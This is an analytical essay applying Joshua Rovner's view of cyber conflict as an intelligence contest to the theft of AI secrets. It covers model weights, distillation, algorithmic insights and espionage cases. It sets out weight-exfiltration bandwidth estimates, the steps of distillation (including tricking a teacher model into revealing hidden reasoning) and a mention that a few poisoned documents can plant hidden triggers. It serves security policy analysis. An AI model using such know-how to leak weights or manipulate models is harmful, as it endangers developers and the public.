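# Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest, and What It Implies for AI Secrets

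## What it means to call cyber conflict an intelligence contest

In cyber conflict, states and groups that work for or alongside them use computer networks to spy on, mislead or damage their rivals. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, described it as an intelligence contest after a year as scholar-in-residence at the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, and at Cyber Command, the US military command for operations in computer networks. Officials and journalists had for years discussed it as a kind of war, but Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, argued that most of what states do to each other in cyberspace has little to do with force. They steal information, protect their own and corrupt their rivals', mostly in secret and with no end point.

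Rovner made the argument during a dispute over American cyber policy. In 2018 the Department of Defense had promised to "defend forward", meaning to stop attacks before they reached American targets. Cyber Command had adopted "persistent engagement", which meant contesting adversaries continuously so that the burden on them would grow. Supporters drew on Thomas Schelling, the theorist of bargaining and deterrence, and held that steady competition below the level of armed conflict would show both sides where the limits lay. Critics feared escalation because an intrusion made for defence can look just like preparation for an attack, and in a crisis that resemblance could start a spiral into war. Rovner objected that supporters and critics both relied on strategic theory, the body of ideas about how states use force and threats, to explain an activity that mostly involves no force.

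Chesney, Smeets and colleagues debated whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest in *Policy Roundtable* in 2020, and all of them took intelligence to mean more than gathering facts. Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, defines it there as the sustained use of secret means for sovereign purposes. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, shortens this to "secret statecraft". Counter-intelligence means detecting, blocking and misleading a rival's spies. Covert action is secret activity meant to influence or damage a rival rather than collect information about it.

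Two kinds of AI secret, model weights and algorithmic insights, are obvious targets in such a rivalry. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own chips without paying to train it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, so a state that obtains them can improve its own models. Rovner's essays concern cyber operations in general and discuss neither kind of secret, so applying the essays to AI is an inference.

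### The five elements

The first element of Rovner's intelligence contest is a race to collect more and better information. His example is China, which has broken into foreign networks mainly to steal intellectual property, but also to collect political and military information. The second element is exploitation, which means using stolen information to gain a practical advantage. He again cites China, which has tried to use what it stole to make up for weaknesses in its conventional forces, with results he judges mixed.

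Third, each side covertly tries to undermine the other's morale, institutions and alliances, as Russia did when it tried to set Americans against one another around the 2016 election. The fourth element is sabotage. Rovner cites the alleged operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and Iran's alleged disabling of thousands of workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Fifth, states pre-position assets by gaining access in peacetime that would yield intelligence in a war. Rovner notes that this is the only element that even hints at combat. The FBI had warned that Russian state hackers were using compromised routers to keep a lasting presence in other people's networks, and perhaps to prepare later attacks.

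Rovner has changed the wording of the fourth element. In 2019 it was sabotage of an adversary's capabilities in general. A year later, in his contribution to Chesney and colleagues, he narrowed it to the adversary's *intelligence* capabilities but kept Natanz and Saudi Aramco as examples. These fit the older wording better, because an enrichment plant and an oil company are not intelligence services. His more recent work is broad again. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines sabotage as weaponizing friction, the ordinary hitches and quarrels that slow down any organisation, to degrade a system from within. It lists possible targets ranging from factories and research institutes to military headquarters.

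A military contest, by contrast, is a test of physical power. Rovner's two accounts separate it from an intelligence contest on four points.

| | Intelligence contest | Military contest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To have more and better information than the rival | To compel the rival by force, or convince it that it would lose |
| Openness | Secret; success means keeping the other side in the dark | Largely visible; a show of strength deters only a rival who sees it |
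| End point | None required | The bloodshed has to stop, with a shared understanding of who is stronger |
| Measure of success | Whether leaders gain an advantage in their decisions, which each leader judges differently | Ground taken, enemy personnel killed or captured |

He concedes that military and intelligence contests overlap a good deal. States hide military innovations when they hope to use them to win a war rather than deter one, armies deceive each other in battle, and hidden access to a rival's network is similar to having forward-deployed troops.

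### Deterrence, coercion and keeping score

Rovner's view of cyber conflict as an intelligence contest implies that threats will seldom stop a rival service from collecting intelligence. A state can deter by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely. Punishment requires a believable threat and, as Rovner observes in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020), no one is likely to believe that a state will use violence to stop espionage. Small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Rovner also points to research suggesting that people are less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for physical violence. Making success look unlikely does not help much either, because spying and harassment through networks cost so little that an intruder who fails can try again.

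Victims' tolerance of covert operations also limits what those operations can force them to do. Coercion works when the target fears further harm enough to change course, and Rovner finds little evidence that threats without physical force have that effect. Lindsay's view, as his critics in Chesney and colleagues summarise it, is that a state must communicate its capability and resolve unambiguously to coerce another, which is difficult in cyberspace. The need for secrecy also makes coercion harder, because a state that reveals exactly what it can do to a rival's network prompts the rival to fix the vulnerability.

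It is also hard to tell who is winning. Rovner imagines an observer who can see everything that two rival powers have collected. The observer could tell which side had gathered more, and perhaps which had broken into harder targets, but not which was winning. A state may not understand the information it has, and a larger collection contains more noise. A stolen design still has to be reverse-engineered, and political leaders may ignore an intelligence service that does everything well. Public counts of attacks do not help much either, because attacks can increase simply because the internet grows, even while security improves. Rovner offers only rough indicators: attackers leave some types of target alone, a smaller share of state attacks falls on private firms, and states give up malware that they cannot control.

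Rovner makes one large exception to his scepticism about deterrence, for major attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Such an attack could seriously harm civilians, so a threat of ferocious retaliation is believable. It probably also takes a lot of time, money and organisation, which gives the attacker reason to think twice before wasting the investment. Rovner suggests that these risks may explain why great powers appeared to have prepared to sabotage each other's infrastructure but gone no further.

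Where threats fail, restraint can still develop through habit. During the Cold War, Rovner writes, Soviet and American services came to observe tacit "rules of the game". Each expected aggressive counter-intelligence from the other, but not against family members. Rovner gives kidnapping and torture as examples of methods that such rules exclude. Services follow the rules out of self-interest, because once the lines are clear, the diplomatic harm from crossing one outweighs the value of whatever they might learn. On this view, success in the contest means gaining an information advantage without creating new dangers, and the rules make this possible.

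### The roundtable, the book and two objections

Robert Chesney, a law professor, and Max Smeets, a security researcher, asked the six contributors to their roundtable whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. None of the six defends the old picture of cyber war, but they split almost evenly on the question. Rovner and Lindsay say yes. Nina Kollars accepts the label but denies that states are the main players, since private firms and individuals collect and analyse so much of the data. Warner says no, partly because he thinks cyberspace lets states operate on a scale that secrecy used to prevent. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett also say no. Their rival view, cyber persistence theory, holds that constant campaigns short of war can together shift national power.

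The editors point out that if cyber conflict is old intelligence practice in a new medium, states have less need to negotiate new norms for it, because the rules are already established in practice. In that case, victory is also no longer an achievable goal.

Chesney and Smeets expanded the debate into a 2023 book, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive*, adding chapters on secrecy and private actors and case studies of China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The country chapters matter because the roundtable had argued mostly from American institutions. Mark Peters, a retired US Air Force officer, reviewed the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He reports that Lyu Jinghua, a retired Chinese officer, presents China's operations as a defence of its ideology and considers cyber activity legitimate when it helps the country grow without physically destroying anything. He also reports that Valeriy Akimenko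 and Keir Giles see Russia's cyber activity as a continuation of its long-standing information operations. Peters was unpersuaded by the book, because he found no agreement among the contributors and thought they underrated physical effects such as the Natanz sabotage and the power cuts in Ukraine.

Louise Marie Hurel identifies a different gap in RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*. Many governments buy hacking tools mainly to watch their own citizens, and a theory about states spying on one another explains little about that. She still prefers the intelligence contest theory to the idea of "cyber war".

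Warner's most basic objection is to the word "contest." He argues in Chesney and colleagues that intelligence always supplements some other state function, whether war, diplomacy or internal security. States managed all three for thousands of years without standing intelligence services. Modern intelligence developed within armed forces, which still supply most of its resources, so he sees no sense in opposing intelligence methods to military ones. He says Rovner should have claimed only that his five elements show intelligence serving diplomatic or internal-security purposes rather than strictly military ones.

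Rovner's essay in the same roundtable can be read as a reply. He agrees that intelligence is not independent of the policy it serves, but notes that a contest over secrets can continue even when leaders do not know what they want, because an information advantage keeps their options open. Lindsay responds more pointedly, arguing that Cyber Command has bureaucratic reasons to describe its work in military terms, much as the early US Air Force promoted strategic bombing to justify its independence.

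Warner seems right about goals, but it is less clear that this weakens Rovner's conclusions. Those rest on whether a threat of retaliation is believable and whether anyone can measure the results, neither of which depends much on which department reads the stolen file. The objection is stronger when stolen information is used directly to aim a weapon.

A second criticism comes from a sympathiser. Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, wants to keep the concept and cut it in two. Collecting and exploiting information is espionage; undermining morale and sabotaging capabilities is covert action; pre-positioning sits somewhat apart. He gives four reasons for the cut:

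- Espionage prepares for some later gain, whereas the effect of a covert operation is usually the point of it.
- Spies hide to keep their access. Sponsors of covert action hide for political reasons, such as managing escalation or deceiving their own public, and those reasons are clues to their motives.
- Rivals can often see a covert operation even when the public cannot, so it can carry a signal.
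- Analysts can score covert action more easily, as scholars have already done for attempts at regime change and election meddling.

Espionage and covert action also call for different responses. Russia's breach of the software firm SolarWinds, which exposed US government agencies, looked like espionage, and Poznansky recommends greater resilience in response. Russian election meddling was covert action, for which he thinks some form of signalling may be appropriate. A government that confuses the two may show patience when it should push back, or the reverse.

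He admits that the line blurs, since Russia could have used its access through SolarWinds to cause damage as well as to spy. The distinction is still an improvement, because Rovner's claim about deterrence is strong for espionage but weaker for covert action, where a victim has more ways to respond. In later work, Rovner and colleagues make a similar move by separating sabotage from both covert action and subversion and giving it its own logic.

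Lindsay's *Age of Deception* (2025) restates the argument about secret statecraft at book length and extends it to cybersecurity as a whole. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, accepts that argument for sophisticated state operations against well-defended targets but rejects it for the rest. He points out that ransomware gangs and the major computer worms of the early 2000s depended far more on widespread software flaws than on elaborate deception. That is a good reason to limit the thesis to rivalry between states, to which Rovner first applied it.

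### The evidence from Ukraine and after

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test of the view that cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, because a leading cyber power was fighting a large conventional war. Rovner had suspected that Russia would begin with a burst of operations to cripple Ukrainian communications, though he doubted that it would work. In *Sabotage and War in Cyberspace*, Rovner (2022) admitted that he was surprised by what happened. Microsoft's reports on the first months showed mostly espionage and propaganda, with a little sabotage. The reports listed about half a dozen cases in which malware hit a target ahead of Russian troops, but Rovner found the link between the cyber and military operations tenuous in some of them. Ambitious sabotage requires detailed intelligence, malware built for the particular target and access that can be lost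 overnight. A country at war also defends itself by moving its data to the cloud, building backup channels and calling on allies.

Later assessments mostly agree. Maschmeyer (2024) judges most of the cyber operations strategically inconsequential, with a few exceptions, including an attack on the power grid in 2022 and the outage at the mobile operator Kyivstar in 2023. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, finds that attacks on civilian services stiffened Ukrainian morale, as bombing campaigns against civilians have tended to do. In his account, Russian military intelligence had long-running access to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. It risked that access, a source in Rovner's terms, to sabotage a service that the company restored within days.

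All this fits the claim that cyber operations are a poor means of coercion, but one war cannot prove it. Rovner lists other plausible explanations, including Western help, stronger Ukrainian defences than expected and Russia's wish to spare networks it hoped to occupy. Public evidence is also skewed because, as Chatham House has pointed out, operations designed to stay hidden may never come to light.

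Cyber operations can do harm without being decisive. In RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, Dan Black describes how Russian units turned from civilian targets to soldiers' phones as the war went on. They disguised malware as Ukrainian military apps, tricked soldiers into linking their Signal accounts to devices under Russian control, and extracted messages from captured phones. Black reports that investigators traced a lethal strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to one soldier's compromised Signal account. Rovner would predict this kind of espionage, and Warner would insist that it is also part of the use of force.

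*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that before the US-Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, Israel used hacked traffic cameras and mobile networks to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be at a meeting, and then struck. The access had taken years to build, but much of its value faded once bombs disrupted people's routines, and Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the attack.

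American officials then talked about it. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, sees an emerging US policy of publicising offensive cyber operations. Donald Trump had already credited American "expertise" for the blackout in Caracas during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is uncertain how much of the blackout was caused by a cyber operation, since Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, reports significant physical damage to at least three substations. If a cyber operation did cause part of it, Rovner's infrastructure exception needs to be qualified, because fear of ferocious retaliation restrains an attacker only when the victim is strong enough to retaliate. The publicity also weakens his contrast between secret and open rivalry, though less than it first appears to, because officials spoke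 only after the operations had begun, when surprise had already served its purpose.

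## Stealing model weights and copying model outputs

Rovner warns that headlines about the latest breach tend to conflate stealing information with gaining something from it. His point that a stolen design is not yet a working copy is harder to apply to AI, because a thief can use a model's weights or outputs far more easily than the plans of a fighter jet.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, compared China's attempt to match American stealth aircraft with Imperial Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War. They concluded that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy now than they were then, despite globalisation and better communications. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), who interviewed both researchers for The Diplomat, that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out technical details or give no help with fitting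 the parts together. Impurities in the casting of a turbine blade can cause a disaster, and the knowledge of how to avoid them is spread among many engineers who have never written all of it down. China had worked on jet engines of this type since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but at the time of the interview its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

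Political scientists objected that a determined state will find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills come only with long experience, no matter how determined the state is.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Model weights are the finished product, so a copy works as well as the original and a thief has nothing to reverse engineer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists only two requirements for running a stolen model, computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

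Using the model widely is more expensive. An intelligence service needs only a few chips to study a stolen model or use it against selected targets, but offering it to a whole economy takes data centres full of chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that American export controls and a shortage of capital leave Chinese AI companies with much less computing power than their American rivals.

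A thief that wants to build a better model than the one it stole also faces the problem the Gillis describe. Weights do not come with the training data or the methods that produced them, and much of the skill of training a large model is unwritten, like the skill of casting turbine blades. That barrier may be getting lower. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that companies now write down their working knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which means hackers can copy more of it.

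By a rough calculation, stealing the best American model once might save a Chinese lab about six months. The research group Epoch AI merges many tests of AI ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, so the theft would immediately gain the lab about 7 points. If its own models kept improving by 14 points a year, they would match the stolen one in about six months.

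This assumes that the thief takes the best model as soon as it is ready, has enough chips to run it, and learns nothing from it that speeds up its own research. The last assumption is the weakest, because a lab could use the stolen model to write training data or help its researchers, and some of the benefit would then outlast the six months. The thief would also gain more by taking an unreleased model that was well ahead of the public ones. Even so, the benefit of a single theft fades unless the thief can repeat it or learn from it.

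### Getting the weights out

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, AI companies, the security industry and elsewhere, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking unpatched software to bribery, extortion and military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and matched each class with the level of security needed to stop it.

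| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
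| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the third level would hold off anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

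*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from spring 2026, puts the frontier labs at roughly the third level, which would mean they can cope with criminals and disgruntled employees but not with a determined state. This is one commentator's estimate, and the labs publish few details that could be used to check it. Anthropic reports some fourth-level measures, including limits on outgoing traffic, though it enforces those limits in its network rather than in hardware.

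Such limits work because weight files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, a thief could copy all of it in about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take about 93 days, giving defenders more time to notice. The thief could shorten both times by compressing the weights first. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, already stores one of its models at half a byte per weight, which would cut the 93 days to about 46.

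RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm the service. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a heavily used model needs a loose limit. A company that sends its customers a million words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs 48 megabits a second just to send the text. A limit that allows this would also let a thief who could use all of that bandwidth take the trillion weights in under two days. The limit is therefore easiest to apply to models that few people use.

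The public record up to spring 2026 contains leaks and break-ins at AI companies, but no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. RAND counts one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned about the company's technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model restricted to selected organisations. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights. The lack of a confirmed state theft is weak reassurance, because many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

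### China's mixed motives

Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China had until recently had little reason to steal American models. In his view, the United States is racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to spread good, cheap models as widely as possible. A state with that aim does not need the best weights. China also blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified it had not bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale.

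Chinese officials have reason to distrust a stolen model, too. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents slipped into a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger. Lohn adds that source code Anthropic accidentally leaked in 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A thief cannot easily tell whether stolen weights contain something similar.

On the other side, the best models have begun to give their owners an advantage in hacking. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which makes them attractive targets whatever their models are worth. Stealing AI technology would help Chinese industry and weaken American companies abroad. Lohn's most interesting point is that outsiders could not try Mythos for themselves, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do.

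This last motive fits Rovner's theory best. A government that steals a restricted model to find out what its rival can do is collecting traditional intelligence, much as it would by examining a rival's new radar. The theft succeeds even if the thief never deploys the model, so the shortage of chips hardly matters.

### How distillation works

A Chinese lab can acquire some of an American model's abilities without breaking into anything, by training its own model on the American model's outputs. This is called distillation. RAND includes it among its 38 methods, although the original weights never leave the company that owns them.

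1. The developer gets access to the stronger model, called the teacher. American companies do not sell to China, so a Chinese developer may go through resellers or through proxy services that hide where a request comes from.
2. It sends the teacher a very large number of questions, chosen to cover the skills it wants, such as programming or mathematics.
3. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, so the developer may try to trick the teacher into revealing steps that it normally hides.
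4. It trains its own model, the student, on the pairs of questions and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer.

The student learns to imitate the teacher on the questions in the collection and, if the training goes well, on similar new ones, but it does not become a copy. Kyle Chan says distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, whose published research contains real innovations that American researchers recognise.

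### The accusations of September 2026

Suspicions of Chinese distillation go back to at least 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed that people allegedly linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns".

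The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction. They say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, and that it has greatly shortened their development times and reduced their costs.

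Billions of tokens is a small amount of text by the standards of model training. Ten billion tokens come to roughly 40 gigabytes, while RAND repeats a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 10 terabytes, some 250 times as much. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference. The volume therefore does not refute the agencies, though it does not establish that distillation is central either.

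The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve came out too late to help train those versions, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The charge about the original models could still be true, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, but the list does not establish it, and the mistake is a reason for caution about the advisory's other details.

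Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson instead called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson said the American claims had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

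The Commerce Ministry has a point about the law. The American agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique, and object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the companies' terms of use. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. In April 2026, senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which might make distillation explicitly illegal, though Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter model theft.

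### Do small gains add up?

Distillation shows clearly where Rovner and the cyber persistence theorists disagree. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue in Chesney and colleagues that scholars are wrong to look for coercion in cyberspace, because states mostly pursue "cyber faits accomplis" there. An attacker takes something of limited value and keeps it because the victim does not know about the loss or is unable or unwilling to respond. One such gain matters little, but a long campaign of them can shift the balance of power without anyone making a threat.

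Their main example is North Korea. United Nations experts estimated in 2019 that it had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, which weakened the sanctions meant to stop those programmes. The example is strong partly because stolen money can be used without reverse engineering. The Gillis' jet engines are at the other extreme, since decades of work and extensive espionage had still not produced a reliable one. Much of the disagreement between the two camps may be about whether a stolen secret is more like money or a jet engine. Weights are closer to money, although they need chips to run and lose value within months. Distilled answers are somewhere in between, because the thief still has to train a model on them.

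In several ways, distillation resembles what Fischerkeller and Harknett describe. Each request gains almost nothing, and none would justify retaliation on its own. The victim cannot take back what the student model has learned, especially once a Chinese lab has published the model's weights. Fischerkeller and Harknett also say that Lindsay and other supporters of the intelligence contest theory claim deception does not scale, because each new target requires its own effort. Distillation counts against that claim because the same proxies and much the same questions will work on several American companies at once.

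It is less clear that the gains accumulate. Chinese models have tended to stay about half a year behind American ones, even though, if the agencies are right, their makers were distilling on a huge scale during that time. The advisory also shows the same companies returning to each new generation of American models. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o for its Kimi K2 model and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. A lab that has to keep distilling newer models resembles an intelligence service, which has to keep collecting because its reports go out of date.

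The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already check for such tampering. One side is corrupting the information that the other steals, which is close to Rovner's definition of an intelligence contest.

A steady gap is ambiguous evidence, however, because nobody knows how large it would have been without distillation. Kyle Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If distillation helps Chinese labs stay only half a year behind on a fraction of that budget, it has already been very valuable to them. Chan also notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site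 for sharing models. Lohn thinks these cheap models are taking business from American companies and reducing American leverage abroad. This is the sort of gradual shift in power that Fischerkeller and Harknett predict, although distillation explains only part of it.

Restricted models offer a way to test the two views, because Chinese labs cannot easily distil a model that only a few trusted organisations may use. If the labs trail much further behind the abilities of these models than behind those of models any customer can query, distillation probably accounts for a good part of their progress. The next question would be whether a lab that lost access altogether could keep pace. If the lab soon slipped back, the victim would have shown that it could close off the source, which would support Rovner's view. If the lab kept pace on its own, its earlier gains would have turned into lasting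 strength, which would support Fischerkeller and Harknett. At present the evidence on capability leans towards Rovner, while the evidence on cost and market share leans towards his critics.

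## Infiltrating AI companies and guarding their methods

Stealing a lab's weights means moving a very large file past its defences, but a spy can sometimes steal its methods just by listening. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the theft of methods. These insights include ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it more cheaply. The same insight can exist in code on a laptop, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads, so a lab that protects one copy may leave the others exposed.

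An insight that fits into a few sentences can be as valuable as one that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, such as a training system. Experts told the RAND team that an idea like the one behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

A stolen method can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had stolen the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them could sell the method to someone better equipped.

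### What a lead in methods is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At that rate, a lab that steals methods *m* months ahead of its own needs 2^(*m*/8) times less computing for the same result. If the stolen methods are 16 months ahead, it needs a quarter of the computing, so a lab with 10,000 chips could do work that would otherwise take 40,000.

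The eight-month halving time is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), the source of the estimate, gives a range of about 5 to 14 months, so a 16-month lead could be worth anything from a little over twofold to about ninefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that better algorithms make models of a given ability about three times cheaper to run each year, close to the 2.8 times implied by halving every eight months. However, that finding is about the cost of running models, not training them.

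A real theft would probably gain less than fourfold, because the rate covers all improvements together and a single stolen technique is only one of them. Chinese models are also about half a year behind the American leaders, not 16 months. If that whole gap came from methods, closing it would save a factor of about 1.7.

A fourfold gain in efficiency would not make up for China's shortage of chips either. In his testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Methods four times as efficient would make that equivalent to 4 to 8% of US output, although Chinese companies also rent and smuggle foreign chips.

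### How methods get out

The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out, and the team combined their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores. The team compared these with the experts' scores for defences to see where a proposed level of security was too weak or needlessly strict.

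The resulting list has 44 attack routes. Most also appear in RAND's 2024 study of model weights, but six are new. The new routes include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing out a secret in conversation. Most of the six exist because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or displaying it. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, relays a warning from Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counter-intelligence operative, that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app.

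The experts rated attacks that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for all five of RAND's classes of attacker. These range from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. Even the weakest attacker can use an exposed password or a talkative former employee, because the defender has already made the mistake.

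These scores are the opinions of 20 people, not a count of real thefts. Yes-or-no answers also don't capture differences in skill, since an amateur might fool an employee once while a professional service could do it repeatedly. Still, the finding suggests that a lab could spend heavily on computer security and remain easy to steal from.

A lab's own AI tools are another route to its secrets. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee something the company meant to keep from them. It may also reveal the working knowledge that, as Lohn observed, companies now write down for AI agents.

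### Three cases

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of confidential AI material from Google, where he was an engineer, while setting up a company in China without telling his employer. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They alleged that he had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese companies.

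Ding's espionage conviction does not show that anyone in Beijing directed him. American law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, but not that the government asked for it.

The OpenAI case has not reached trial. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since 2025. Prosecutors allege that he plugged an audio recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where it worked for several days. They also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He is charged with intercepting oral communications. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that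 the complaint does not allege spying, and that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that the Saudi government booked him a one-way flight to Riyadh. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bail. This shows Saudi interest in Alfozan, but a government can court an engineer, or help a citizen in trouble, without having told him to spy. Judge Alex Tse at first kept him in jail as a flight risk, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence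 of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

Spies also target people outside the labs. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July they posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick the recipients into revealing their passwords.

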